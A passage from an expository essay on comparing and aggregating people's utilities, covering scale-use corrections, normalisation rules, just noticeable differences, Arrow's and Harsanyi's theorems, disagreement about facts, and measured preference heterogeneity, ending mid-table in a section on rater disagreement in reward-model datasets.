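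Adding up what people would pay for something still compares their gains, and it gives more weight to the rich. Ng recommends this method for most purposes, treating a dollar as a dollar whoever receives it, because willingness to pay is easier to measure than happiness. Argenziano and Gilboa note that a competitive market produces an allocation that maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with more weight on people to whom an extra dollar matters less. If everyone's utility rises with the logarithm of their money, and they are equally sensitive to it, a person with $100,000 gets ten times the weight of a person with $10,000, which Argenziano and Gilboa call "one dollar one vote".

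### Do people report their happiness on the same scale?

Survey researchers often ask people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction from 0 to 10. If Ana answers 7 and Ben answers 6, concluding that Ana is happier assumes that both turn happiness into numbers by the same rule. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out that this already assumes we can compare people. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* gives a reason to doubt that the rule is the same. To use the scale, you have to decide which lives it covers. If the top is the life of the basketball star LeBron James, you may give your own life a lower number than if the top is the best life you could realistically have.

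Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how differently people use such scales. Their main sample was 3,358 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They answered 33 questions about their well-being over the past year by moving a slider between 0, "Lowest level possible", and 100, "Highest level possible". They also used the slider to answer 18 calibration questions, designed to have the same true answer for everybody. Some were about the lives of imaginary people, and others were about things on the screen, such as how dark a circle was. If two people rate the same circle 60 and 75, they are probably using the slider differently.

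People who gave higher numbers to the calibration questions also tended to rate their own well-being higher, and people whose calibration answers were more spread out gave more spread-out answers about their lives. Apart from random error, each person's calibration answers were close to a stretched and shifted version of everybody else's. So two numbers describe how a person uses the slider, just as a and b describe the change from u to au + b. Someone who stretches answers around 50 by a factor of 1.2 and then adds 5 would report 43 and 67 where an average person would report 40 and 60.

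Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one topic to another. When they retested people after a median of seven weeks, about half of the variation in the shift and nearly 90% of the variation in the stretch had persisted. Correcting for these differences barely changed how life satisfaction was related to characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. The biggest effect was on inequality, where removing random error and differences in scale use cut the variance in well-being between people by more than half.

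The correction also made people's ratings of their own height on the slider agree better with their height in ordinary units, which suggests that it removes real differences in how people use numbers. The sample was diverse but did not represent any national population. The circle ratings also show only how people use numbers, not how strongly they feel. If Ben feels everything twice as strongly as Ana, but both see the same circle and give it the same number, the correction will not reveal the difference, so Jevons's hidden ratio could remain undetected however much of this calibration is done.

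### Equal range and equal variance

Another approach is to set the exchange rate by a rule. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose one of four options together and have the following von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum, equal range | Sum, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal-range rule is the scaling from 0 to 1 that we used for the cities. Ana's and Ben's numbers already run from 0 to 1, so we add them, and B has the highest total. No option is better for Ben than B, and B also gives Ana a little utility.

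The equal-variance rule divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers typically lie from their average. Ana's is about 0.42, because three of her four options are at or near the bottom. Ben's is 0.5, because two of his options are at the top and two are at the bottom. After this division, one of Ana's original units counts for about 1.19 of Ben's, and A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

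Moving from B to A, Ana gains 0.9 of her units and Ben loses 1 of his. So A is better if one of Ana's units is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, of Ben's. That rate is 1 if we scale their utilities to have equal range, which makes B better, and 1.19 if we scale them to have equal variance, which makes A better.

Equal range gives everyone the same greatest possible influence on a choice between two options, and equal variance takes account of all the options instead of only the best and the worst. But neither rule uses any information about how much Ana and Ben care. If Ana would hardly notice which option they chose and Ben's livelihood depended on it, both rules would scale up her small differences to match his large ones. Argenziano and Gilboa object to equal range because it rules out from the start that Frank is more sensitive than Ted to where he parks. Benjamin and colleagues have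 a similar complaint about standardising each person's survey answers, which removes differences in how people use the scale but also removes real differences in how much their experiences vary.

The results of both rules also depend on which options are listed. Suppose we add an option E that is as far below D for Ben as D is below B, and as bad for Ana as C and D. Ben's range is now twice as long, so the equal-range rule halves the differences between his utilities for the original options. His utilities for A to E become 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the sums become 1.5, 1.1, 1, 0.5 and 0. A now wins instead of B, even though nobody would choose E.

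With equal variance, removing D is enough to change the winner, even though neither Ana nor Ben prefers D to any other option. Over A, B and C alone, Ana's standard deviation is about 0.45 and Ben's is about 0.47. The sums become about 2.22 for A, 2.34 for B and 2.12 for C, so B beats A. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing what anybody wants or adding an option that could win.

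Argenziano and Gilboa raise another objection to equal range when the utilities come from choices among gambles. Two people are dividing a loaf of bread, and each gets utility 0 from none of it and 1 from all of it. One is neutral about risk, so her utility is simply her share. The other dislikes risk, so his utility rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If his utility is the square root of his share, the sum of their utilities is highest when he gets a quarter of the loaf and she gets three quarters. Many people would doubt that disliking risk is a good reason to get less bread.

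### Counting the differences people can notice

The remaining rule uses the limits of perception. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase in a weight that people can detect is roughly proportional to the weight. Psychologists call this increase a just noticeable difference, and usually define it as the increase that people identify correctly 75% of the time.

The psychologist Duncan Luce applied the idea to preferences in 1956. You can't taste the difference between a cup of coffee with no sugar and one with a single grain, or between one grain and two, and so on. If indifference were transitive, you would not care how much sugar was in your coffee. Luce therefore gave each person a threshold, δ, as well as a utility function. The person prefers x to y exactly when

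u(x) − u(y) > δ.

This restricts the utility function much more than a ranking does. We can still multiply u by 10, but then we have to multiply δ by 10 too, so the number of thresholds between two options stays the same. If x is between four and five thresholds above y, and y is between one and two above z, then the difference between x and y is larger than the difference between y and z.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the threshold as a common unit. He wrote: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Following him, we divide each person's utilities by their own δ. Suppose Ana's threshold is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.1. Then 20 thresholds separate Ana's best option from her worst, and 10 separate Ben's. The totals for A, B, C and D are 20, 12, 10 and 0, so A wins. If we swap the thresholds, the totals are 10, 21, 20 and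 0, and B wins. Adding or removing an option doesn't change how the others rank, as long as it doesn't change the thresholds.

Edgeworth treated his principle as an unprovable axiom, but Ng derived it from other assumptions. The main one is that if half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y, then x is better for society. If social welfare also varies smoothly, it stays the same when half the people go up a step just too small to notice and the other half go down one. In a group of four, persons 1 and 2 might first go up a step while 3 and 4 go down, and then 1 and 3 go up while 2 and 4 go down. Persons 2 and 3 are then back where they started, 1 is two steps up and 4 is two steps down, and welfare has not changed. So a step for one person is worth exactly as much as a step for another.

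Argenziano and Gilboa reach the same result in another way. In their model, each person cares only about the bundle of goods they receive, and has a continuous, concave utility function u_i and a positive threshold δ_i. Concavity means that extra goods never add more utility than earlier ones did. For any bundle, some other bundle is noticeably better and another is noticeably worse. Society has a concave utility function u_0 over whole allocations and a threshold, which they set to 1. They add one condition, Consistency, which requires that if two allocations differ only in what person i gets, society prefers one to the other exactly when i does.

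They prove that Consistency holds exactly when society's utility is a continuous function that rises with each person's utility and also satisfies

u_0(x) = c + Σ u_i(x_i)/δ_i

across any set of allocations that differ by whole numbers of thresholds for each person. Here x_i is what person i gets, and c is a constant for that set. Each person's weight is 1/δ_i, so somebody with half the threshold gets twice the weight.

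In the key step of the proof, we improve Ana's bundle by exactly one threshold, δ. She doesn't prefer the new bundle, because the gain has to exceed δ, so society doesn't prefer it either, and u_0 has risen by at most 1. If we improve the bundle by any more than δ, she prefers it, so society does too, and u_0 has risen by more than 1. Since u_0 is continuous, a gain of one threshold for Ana must raise it by exactly 1. The same is true for Ben.

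Consistency implicitly assumes that Ana's and Ben's thresholds count equally. Someone who thinks Ben's thresholds matter twice as much as Ana's would want society to respond to improvements too small for Ben to notice, and Consistency forbids this. Argenziano and Gilboa find it natural that society should not be more sensitive than the person affected. They say that we could drop this part of Consistency and instead require society to be indifferent about who gets a one-threshold improvement, which would make the assumption of equality explicit. Their theorem covers only cases where each person has a separate bundle, so it doesn't strictly apply when Ana and Ben choose one option for both.

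Thresholds provide some of the evidence Robbins said was missing. A starving person will notice what an extra dollar a day buys, and someone who already spends $500 a day probably won't. We can observe that difference, but to conclude that the dollar does more good for the poor person, we still have to assume that noticeable steps are worth the same to everyone.

That assumption means that a more discerning person counts for more. Argenziano and Gilboa illustrate this with two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, to be divided between a connoisseur and someone who knows nothing about wine. The connoisseur notices many steps between the bottles and the other person notices few, so under the assumption the connoisseur should get the better bottle. Many people will find this unfair, since she probably became a connoisseur by drinking good wine.

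Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the unfairness comes from looking at a single moment. If the novice gets the good bottle, he may learn to appreciate wine, and his future enjoyment would then count too. They leave modeling this to later work. The reply helps with tastes that people can learn, but some people have duller senses all their lives, and the rule would always give them less weight. Noticing many differences also may not mean caring much about them. A piano tuner may hear tiny differences in pitch but be less upset by an out-of-tune piano than a listener who hears only large differences.

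### Working with a rough exchange rate

The three rules can disagree, and no decisive argument supports any of them. But we don't always need an exact exchange rate. Pivato recalls that the economist Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose Nero gained one unit on some provisional scale and 100,000 other people lost one unit each. Even if Nero's units were worth a thousand times as much as anybody else's, the ratio Jevons imagined, the total loss would be a hundred times the gain.

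Sen turned this into a general method. We give each person i a weight λ_i, and instead of choosing one list of weights, we keep every list that we consider reasonable. Then x is at least as good as y exactly when

Σ λ_i u_i(x) ≥ Σ λ_i u_i(y)

for every list we have kept. If we keep only one list, up to a common multiple, we can rank everything. If we keep all positive weights, we are back to the Pareto principle. Anything in between usually ranks more outcomes than the Pareto principle does but leaves some pairs unranked.

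Only the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's matters. This ratio is the number of Ben's units that one of Ana's is worth. The Pareto principle already ranks B above C, C above D, and A above D. The table shows which other rankings follow from different bounds on the ratio.

| One of Ana's units is worth | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 of Ben's | B is better | C is better |
| 0.5 to 2 of Ben's | unranked | unranked |
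| 1.05 to 1.5 of Ben's | unranked | A is better |
| 1.2 to 3 of Ben's | A is better | A is better |

Even wide bounds can settle the ranking, as in the last row, if they lie entirely on one side of the point where it changes. Somebody who could not decide between equal range and equal variance would have a ratio between 1 and 1.19, but would still not know whether to choose A or B, because the ranking changes within those narrow bounds.

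Pivato thinks that many public decisions resemble Nero's case more than Ana and Ben's. His examples include moving money from the very rich to the very poor, paying for emergency medical care, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. He also suggests how we might get the bounds. Each of us may be fairly good at comparing ourselves with people whose psychology is close to our own, and he shows how to combine these local comparisons into a wider system if they are consistent with one another. He doubts that we can say which of two people is happier when their circumstances are similar and they score about equally on every measure of well-being. If two such people want different things and have to choose together, they may need a method that doesn't depend on knowing who would gain more, such as taking turns or tossing a coin.

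## Must a group that chooses coherently maximise a sum of its members' utilities?

Ana and Ben may have to choose together even if nobody can establish how many of Ben's units one of hers is worth. Economists have therefore also started from conditions that any acceptable method of group choice should meet, and then proved which methods meet them. The two most famous results seem to conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings meets all of his conditions. Harsanyi proved that a group that chooses sensibly among gambles must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

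### Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ana is going on holiday with two friends, Chloe and Dev, instead of with Ben.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Chloe | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Dev | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Two of the three prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, two prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, and two prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the destination. If the friends vote first between Cardiff and Bangkok, and then between the winner and Amsterdam, they go to Amsterdam. If they start with Bangkok and Amsterdam, they go to Cardiff.

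Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.
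- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. Giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking fails the last, because Chloe can change the gap in points between Cardiff and Amsterdam by moving Bangkok in her ranking. Relaxing the second condition doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if we allow the group's ties to be intransitive and keep everything else, there will be a set of people who each have a veto over the group's preferences.

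The method in Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose we had utilities on a common scale, with 1 for each friend's favourite city and 0 for their least favourite. Ana rates Bangkok at 0.75, and the other two friends might rate their middle cities in either of these ways.

| | Total if Chloe rates Amsterdam 0.1 and Dev rates Cardiff 0.9 | Total if Chloe rates Amsterdam 0.9 and Dev rates Cardiff 0.1 |
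|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Bangkok | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Amsterdam | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The two cases have opposite totals but identical rankings, so any method of the kind Arrow studied has to treat them alike. Arrow deliberately left out information beyond the rankings, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's.

Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include utilities. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities alone don't remove the impossibility, because they can't be compared between people. Utilities that can be compared do remove it. If their units are comparable, ranking options by the sum of utilities always gives a ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two options using only people's utilities for those two. If their levels are comparable, ranking options by the utility of the worst-off person also meets these conditions.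 So Arrow's theorem gives us a reason to want comparable utilities, but it doesn't show that we must add them.

Whether we may use them depends partly on the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen thought that a voting method may have to rely on rankings alone, while a planner judging social welfare can be justified in using more information.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached the sum by considering gambles as well as certain outcomes. His theorem has three assumptions:

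- Each member's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The group's preferences among gambles meet them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. This is the Pareto indifference condition.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant:

W(x) = c + Σ w_i u_i(x)

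Coherence alone does not require a group to maximise a sum of its members' utilities. A group that wanted only to build as many statues as possible could rank gambles coherently while ignoring its members. The third assumption ties the group's preferences to theirs.

We can prove the theorem for Ana and Ben in three steps. We write (a, b) for a gamble that gives Ana expected utility a and Ben expected utility b.

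First, the group's utility depends only on this pair of numbers. If two gambles have the same pair, Ana and Ben are each indifferent between them, so the group is too. We can therefore write the group's utility as F(a, b) and choose its zero so that F(0, 0) = 0.

Next, F does not curve. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, Ana's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for the two gambles, and Ben's is halfway between his. The group also values gambles by their expected utility, so its utility for the coin toss is halfway between its utilities for the two gambles. F at a midpoint is therefore the average of its values at the ends. The same reasoning applies to coins with any bias, which gives F(a, 0) = a × F(1, 0) and F(0, b) = b × F(0, 1).

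Finally, toss a fair coin between (a, 0) and (0, b). The result is (a/2, b/2), which the group values at half of a × F(1, 0) + b × F(0, 1). But (a/2, b/2) is also halfway between (a, b) and (0, 0), so its value is half of F(a, b). Hence

F(a, b) = a × F(1, 0) + b × F(0, 1),

and the weights are w_Ana = F(1, 0) and w_Ben = F(0, 1).

This proof assumes that every combination of utilities it uses is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption without stating it. The theorem holds without this assumption, but the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ana and Ben have the same utility function, giving Ana all the weight produces the same group ranking as splitting it equally between them.

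A group that dislikes inequality can't meet all three assumptions, as an example based on one in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online explainer, shows. Suppose the group thinks (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good and (1, 1) is better than either. A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 1 each, so both are indifferent between the toss and (1, 1), and the group must be indifferent too. But the group's utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it must also consider the toss worse than (1, 1).

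Some readers think this conclusion is too strong for such weak assumptions. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the same reasoning to holidays scored for remoteness and duration. If we define the remoteness of a lottery as the average remoteness of its prizes, and say that the value of any package depends only on its remoteness and duration, then a package's value is a straight sum of the two. That is absurd, since we might measure remoteness in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres. Together, the assumptions require a lottery between two packages to be exactly as good as a single package halfway between them, though each assumption seems like a harmless convention on its own.

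The absurdity doesn't carry over directly to people. Nobody has a reason to care about the average remoteness of a lottery, but if Ana meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she is indifferent between gambles that give her the same expected utility. The post is right, though, that the assumptions imply the sum only in combination. Someone who rejects the sum has to give up either the group's coherence over gambles or its deference to unanimous members, and the main objections to Harsanyi are objections to one or the other.

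### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, so a group can maximise a sum and still care very little about one of its members. If we double all of Ana's utilities and halve her weight, W stays the same. With Ben again as Ana's companion and utilities on the scale from 0 to 1, Bangkok has the highest W if their weights are equal. If Ana's weight is more than three times Ben's, Cardiff has the highest W, although it is Ben's worst option.

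The indifference condition even permits negative weights. A group that gave Ben a weight of −1 would be indifferent whenever all its members were, but it would count every gain to him as a loss. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin explain that every weight has to be positive if the group also follows the Pareto principle. To make the weights equal, they add a condition that swapping two people's utilities leaves the outcome equally good. That condition only makes sense if the utilities are already on a common scale, so it relies on the comparison we hoped the theorem would provide.

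Philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to such comparisons. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome thinks the theorem presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from it, given a ranking of social outcomes that we judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a third view, that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. This seems right. We can work out how the group trades Ana's utility against Ben's from its preferences among gambles, but somebody has to decide on those preferences first.

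In another argument, Harsanyi asked what a rational person would choose for a society if they had the same chance of turning out to be any of its members. With two members, each one's utility gets a probability of one half, which seems to make the weights equal automatically. But this observer still has to put Ana's and Ben's utilities on one scale before averaging them. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, develops an objection that the economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised in 1968. Multiplying everybody else's utilities by small enough positive numbers makes one person a dictator, even with equal probabilities. Hammond fixes the scale by letting the observer also choose between different chances of being each person. But this adds preferences about whom to be, which people may not share.

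### Is it a sum of well-being?

Classical utilitarians wanted to maximise total well-being. Harsanyi believed he had proved them right, but Sen and the economist John Weymark disagreed. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices among gambles, and Harsanyi's theorem does not show that they measure how well people's lives go.

Suppose well-being comes in definite amounts, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, Ana and Ben have 5 units of well-being each. In another, Ana has 10 and Ben has none. Total well-being is 10 in both, but the sum of utilities is about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. Harsanyi's group therefore prefers equality of well-being, even though it is neutral about equality of utility. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to gains for people who are badly off.

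A person with this utility function would also rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think one of the theorem's main lessons is that a society's attitude to inequality of well-being has to match its members' attitude to risk in their own well-being. To get utilitarianism from the theorem, we would have to show that it is correct to be neutral about such risks. That would mean a life at a moderate level of well-being is no better for someone than an even chance of doubling that well-being or losing all of it, which few people believe at first.

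Weymark added that even the summing is partly a matter of notation. We could instead record the square of each person's utility, since the squares rank every certain outcome in the same order. The group would then maximise the sum of the square roots of the recorded numbers and make the same choices.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves answers that the objection assumes "well-being" already had a precise scale. She compares it to moving cubic packages into a storeroom. We know which of two packages is bigger, but we can't say whether a package twice as big needs a door twice as wide until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Similarly, people who talked about well-being before the 1940s may have meant something definite by "better off" but nothing definite by "better off by twice as much". On this view,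 Harsanyi gave "well-being" a more exact meaning, on which utilitarianism is true, up to the choice of weights.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi without redefining anything. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must then give the same ranking as the sum of well-being. If people's situations can vary enough, the two sums can always agree only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their well-being, which rules out the square root in our example.

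The weak point is the assumption about extending the ranking. An old-fashioned utilitarian who thinks people are right to be cautious with their own well-being would reject it, because respecting their caution about gambles would conflict with adding up well-being. Greaves objects instead that the proof treats well-being as if it had a definite scale of its own. Her reply seems persuasive for anyone who shares her doubts about such a scale. It is less persuasive for someone who thinks that well-being is pleasure and that pleasures have real sizes, and she accepts that the critics would be correct if "well-being" did refer to some other scale. The dispute matters in practice because Harsanyi's method lets a person's dislike of risk affect their share, as it did for the two people dividing a loaf.

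### Fair chances

Another objection concerns the group's own preferences among gambles. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces it to a 1967 comment by the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose the group has one prize to give, and Ana getting it would be exactly as good for the group as Ben getting it. The group can give it to Ana or toss a coin to choose between her and Ben. By the independence condition, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

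Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of others should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs, so society can't be exempt from the independence condition. He also doubted that randomising made things fairer. Even if it did, he thought an extra lottery would be unnecessary, because the accident of birth had already given everybody an equal chance of being in each position.

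That last argument is hard to accept. If Ana got the prize because the official in charge was her uncle, Ben would hardly be satisfied to hear that he might have been born as Ana. But Diamond's view also has a problem. If the coin lands in Ana's favour and the group still prefers another toss to giving her the prize, it will keep tossing and never hand the prize over. To stop, it has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance.

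A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if the history matters, we should describe it as part of the outcome, so that "Ana wins after a fair toss" and "Ana wins because nobody considered Ben" are different outcomes. The group may then prefer the toss without breaking the independence condition, but this creates a problem with the Pareto condition. If Ben only wants the prize and doesn't mind how he loses it, fairness appears in nobody's utility function, and a group that considers fairness is no longer guided by its members' utilities alone. Diamond's example therefore shows that a coherent group can have reason not to maximise the sum, if fairness can matter even when no one in the group cares about it.

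### Maximin and the product

A group that wants to avoid very unequal outcomes has two well-known alternatives to the sum. Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off member has the highest utility. The product rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining problems, takes each person's gain in utility over what they would get if the group failed to agree, and chooses the option where the product of these gains is highest. Here the three rules choose three different options.

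| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The product rule is attractive because it doesn't need an exchange rate. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 10, every product rises tenfold and Y's is still the largest. The sum would now choose Z, and maximin would choose X.

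But the product rule depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose failing to agree would leave Ben 5 units worse off than first assumed. His gain from each option is then 5 units larger, the products become 60, 56 and 36, and X, Ana's favourite, wins. So Ana can benefit by threatening to make disagreement worse for Ben. X still has the largest sum. Nash's rule may predict what hard bargainers will settle for, but it is a poor account of fairness because it rewards threats.

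Neither rule can satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. In the earlier coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2), both rules give each outcome a score of 0, and they give (1, 1) a score of 1. If the group scores the final outcomes and averages the scores, the toss gets 0, so the group prefers (1, 1) even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent between it and the toss. If the group instead applies the rule to their expected utilities, the toss gets 1, which respects their indifference but ranks the toss above either of its possible outcomes. The group then agrees with Diamond and violates the independence condition.

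Someone who cares about equal results will probably accept the clash with Ana's and Ben's indifference, since one of them will have nothing after the toss, while someone who cares about equal chances will give up independence. The case for the sum is strongest when a group makes many small decisions that affect different people, because gains and losses then tend to even out. The alternatives have more appeal in a single decision with very high stakes, where maximising the sum can leave one person with a disaster.

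### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a project whose result depends on which of two states the world is in.

| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| State 2 | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Ana thinks state 1 is 90% likely, so she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. Ben thinks state 2 is 90% likely, so he also expects +0.6. Both want to go ahead. But if their utilities have equal weight, the total is −2 in either state, so whatever probabilities the group adopts, it should refuse.

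Unequal weights hardly help. If the group thinks the states are equally likely, it expects each person to lose 1 unit, so the weighted sum is negative for any positive weights. It can approve the project only if it puts the probability of one state above 75% and gives the person who gains in that state more than three times the other's weight. If it adopts Ana's probabilities, her weight has to be more than 4.3 times Ben's. The group is then close to doing whatever she wants, but it will still turn down other projects that both of them favour, such as one that Ana likes slightly and Ben likes because he expects to win a large bet on it.

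This is a general problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered groups that combine their members' probabilities in one step and their utilities in another. If such a group adopts any probabilities that all its members share, and never chooses a plan when everybody prefers another, it must take its probabilities from a single member. Philippe Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) does not assume separate steps. He found that when members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, a group with coherent beliefs and values of its own can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one member's, and that a stronger version of the Pareto principle rules out even this.

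Ana and Ben both favour the project, but each does so because they think the other is wrong about the facts, and at most one of them can have good reason to be so confident. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes, but their beliefs about the world don't deserve the same deference. A group that accepts this can respect unanimous preferences when its members agree about the relevant probabilities and otherwise form its own view of the facts. It could give each state a probability of one half and would then reject the project. The drawback is that the group will sometimes overrule a preference all its members share.

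The computer scientist Andrew Critch explored the opposite course in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). He asked how a machine should act for several people with different beliefs if it must never follow a plan when all of them would prefer another. Put simply, the machine calculates each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs and maximises the weighted sum. As evidence arrives, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to that evidence, so people who predict better gain influence.

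Suppose a machine is booking a trip for Ana and Ben together, and it will learn which state holds before it has to choose. Each of them still rates Bangkok at 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1. The machine could promise Bangkok in either state, or it could promise Cardiff in state 1 and Amsterdam in state 2. Ana and Ben each think the second plan gives them a 90% chance of their favourite city, so each expects 0.9 from it and prefers it to Bangkok. If state 1 then occurs, their weights, which were equal, become 9 to 1 in Ana's favour. If they disagreed just as strongly about a second, independent prediction and Ana were right again, the ratio would be 81 to 1.

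Nobody has cheated Ben, since he preferred the plan when they made it. But because his prediction was wrong, he now has almost no say, even in choices unrelated to it. A machine that kept the weights equal would have taken them both to Bangkok, which each of them thought was the worse plan.

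## How much do people's preferences actually differ?

We gave Ana and Ben opposite rankings of the three cities to make the example work. If real people mostly wanted the same things, they would give up little when we combined their utility functions, whatever weights we used. Researchers have measured how much people differ in their attitudes to money, risk and health, and more recently in the AI responses they prefer.

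### Economic choices and health

For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population. The samples were nationally representative, typically with about 1,000 people per country. The researchers chose the 12 questions that, in tests, best predicted people's choices in experiments with real money. To measure patience, for example, interviewers asked whether people would rather have a sum today or a larger one in 12 months. They then raised or lowered the later sum over five questions to estimate the amount at which the person would find both options equally attractive.

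| Preference | Variation between countries | Variation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Taking risks | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 93.0% |

Nationality is a poor predictor of a person's preferences, although countries differ on average. The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. But the spread of attitudes to risk within an average country is about 95% as wide as the spread across the whole sample, so a separate utility function for each country would still combine people who differ a great deal.

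Some of the variation within countries is noise. Careless answers make people look different from their compatriots but largely cancel out in a national average. When researchers have asked the same people similar risk questions twice, the two sets of answers have had a correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that around 40% of the variation is noise. If so, countries account for 9/0.6 = 15% of the real variation in attitudes to risk instead of 9%. Noise would have to make up 82% of the total variation for countries to account for half of the real variation.

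Health economists usually average over such differences on purpose, questioning hundreds or thousands of people to produce one "value set" that gives each state of health a single utility. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, proposed asking people directly how much each aspect of health matters to them. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* describes an online version that takes about seven minutes and yields a separate utility function for each person. This version uses a standard questionnaire that describes health by five aspects, including mobility, pain and anxiety, each with five levels.

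In a trial with 50 people in the UK, these personal functions varied considerably and predicted 80% of their owners' choices between health states. That figure doesn't show how much personalizing the functions helped, since nearly everybody prefers mild pain to extreme pain and an average function would predict such choices too. The average function goes wrong when people have to trade one problem against another. If Ana would accept a lot of anxiety to avoid pain and Ben would do the opposite, it might rate the two problems as equally bad, although neither Ana nor Ben does.

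### What people disagree about in AI responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied two datasets that developers use to train reward models. Four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five raters judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The researchers called a pair divisive if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

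To find out why, they read 100 randomly chosen divisive pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. One disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
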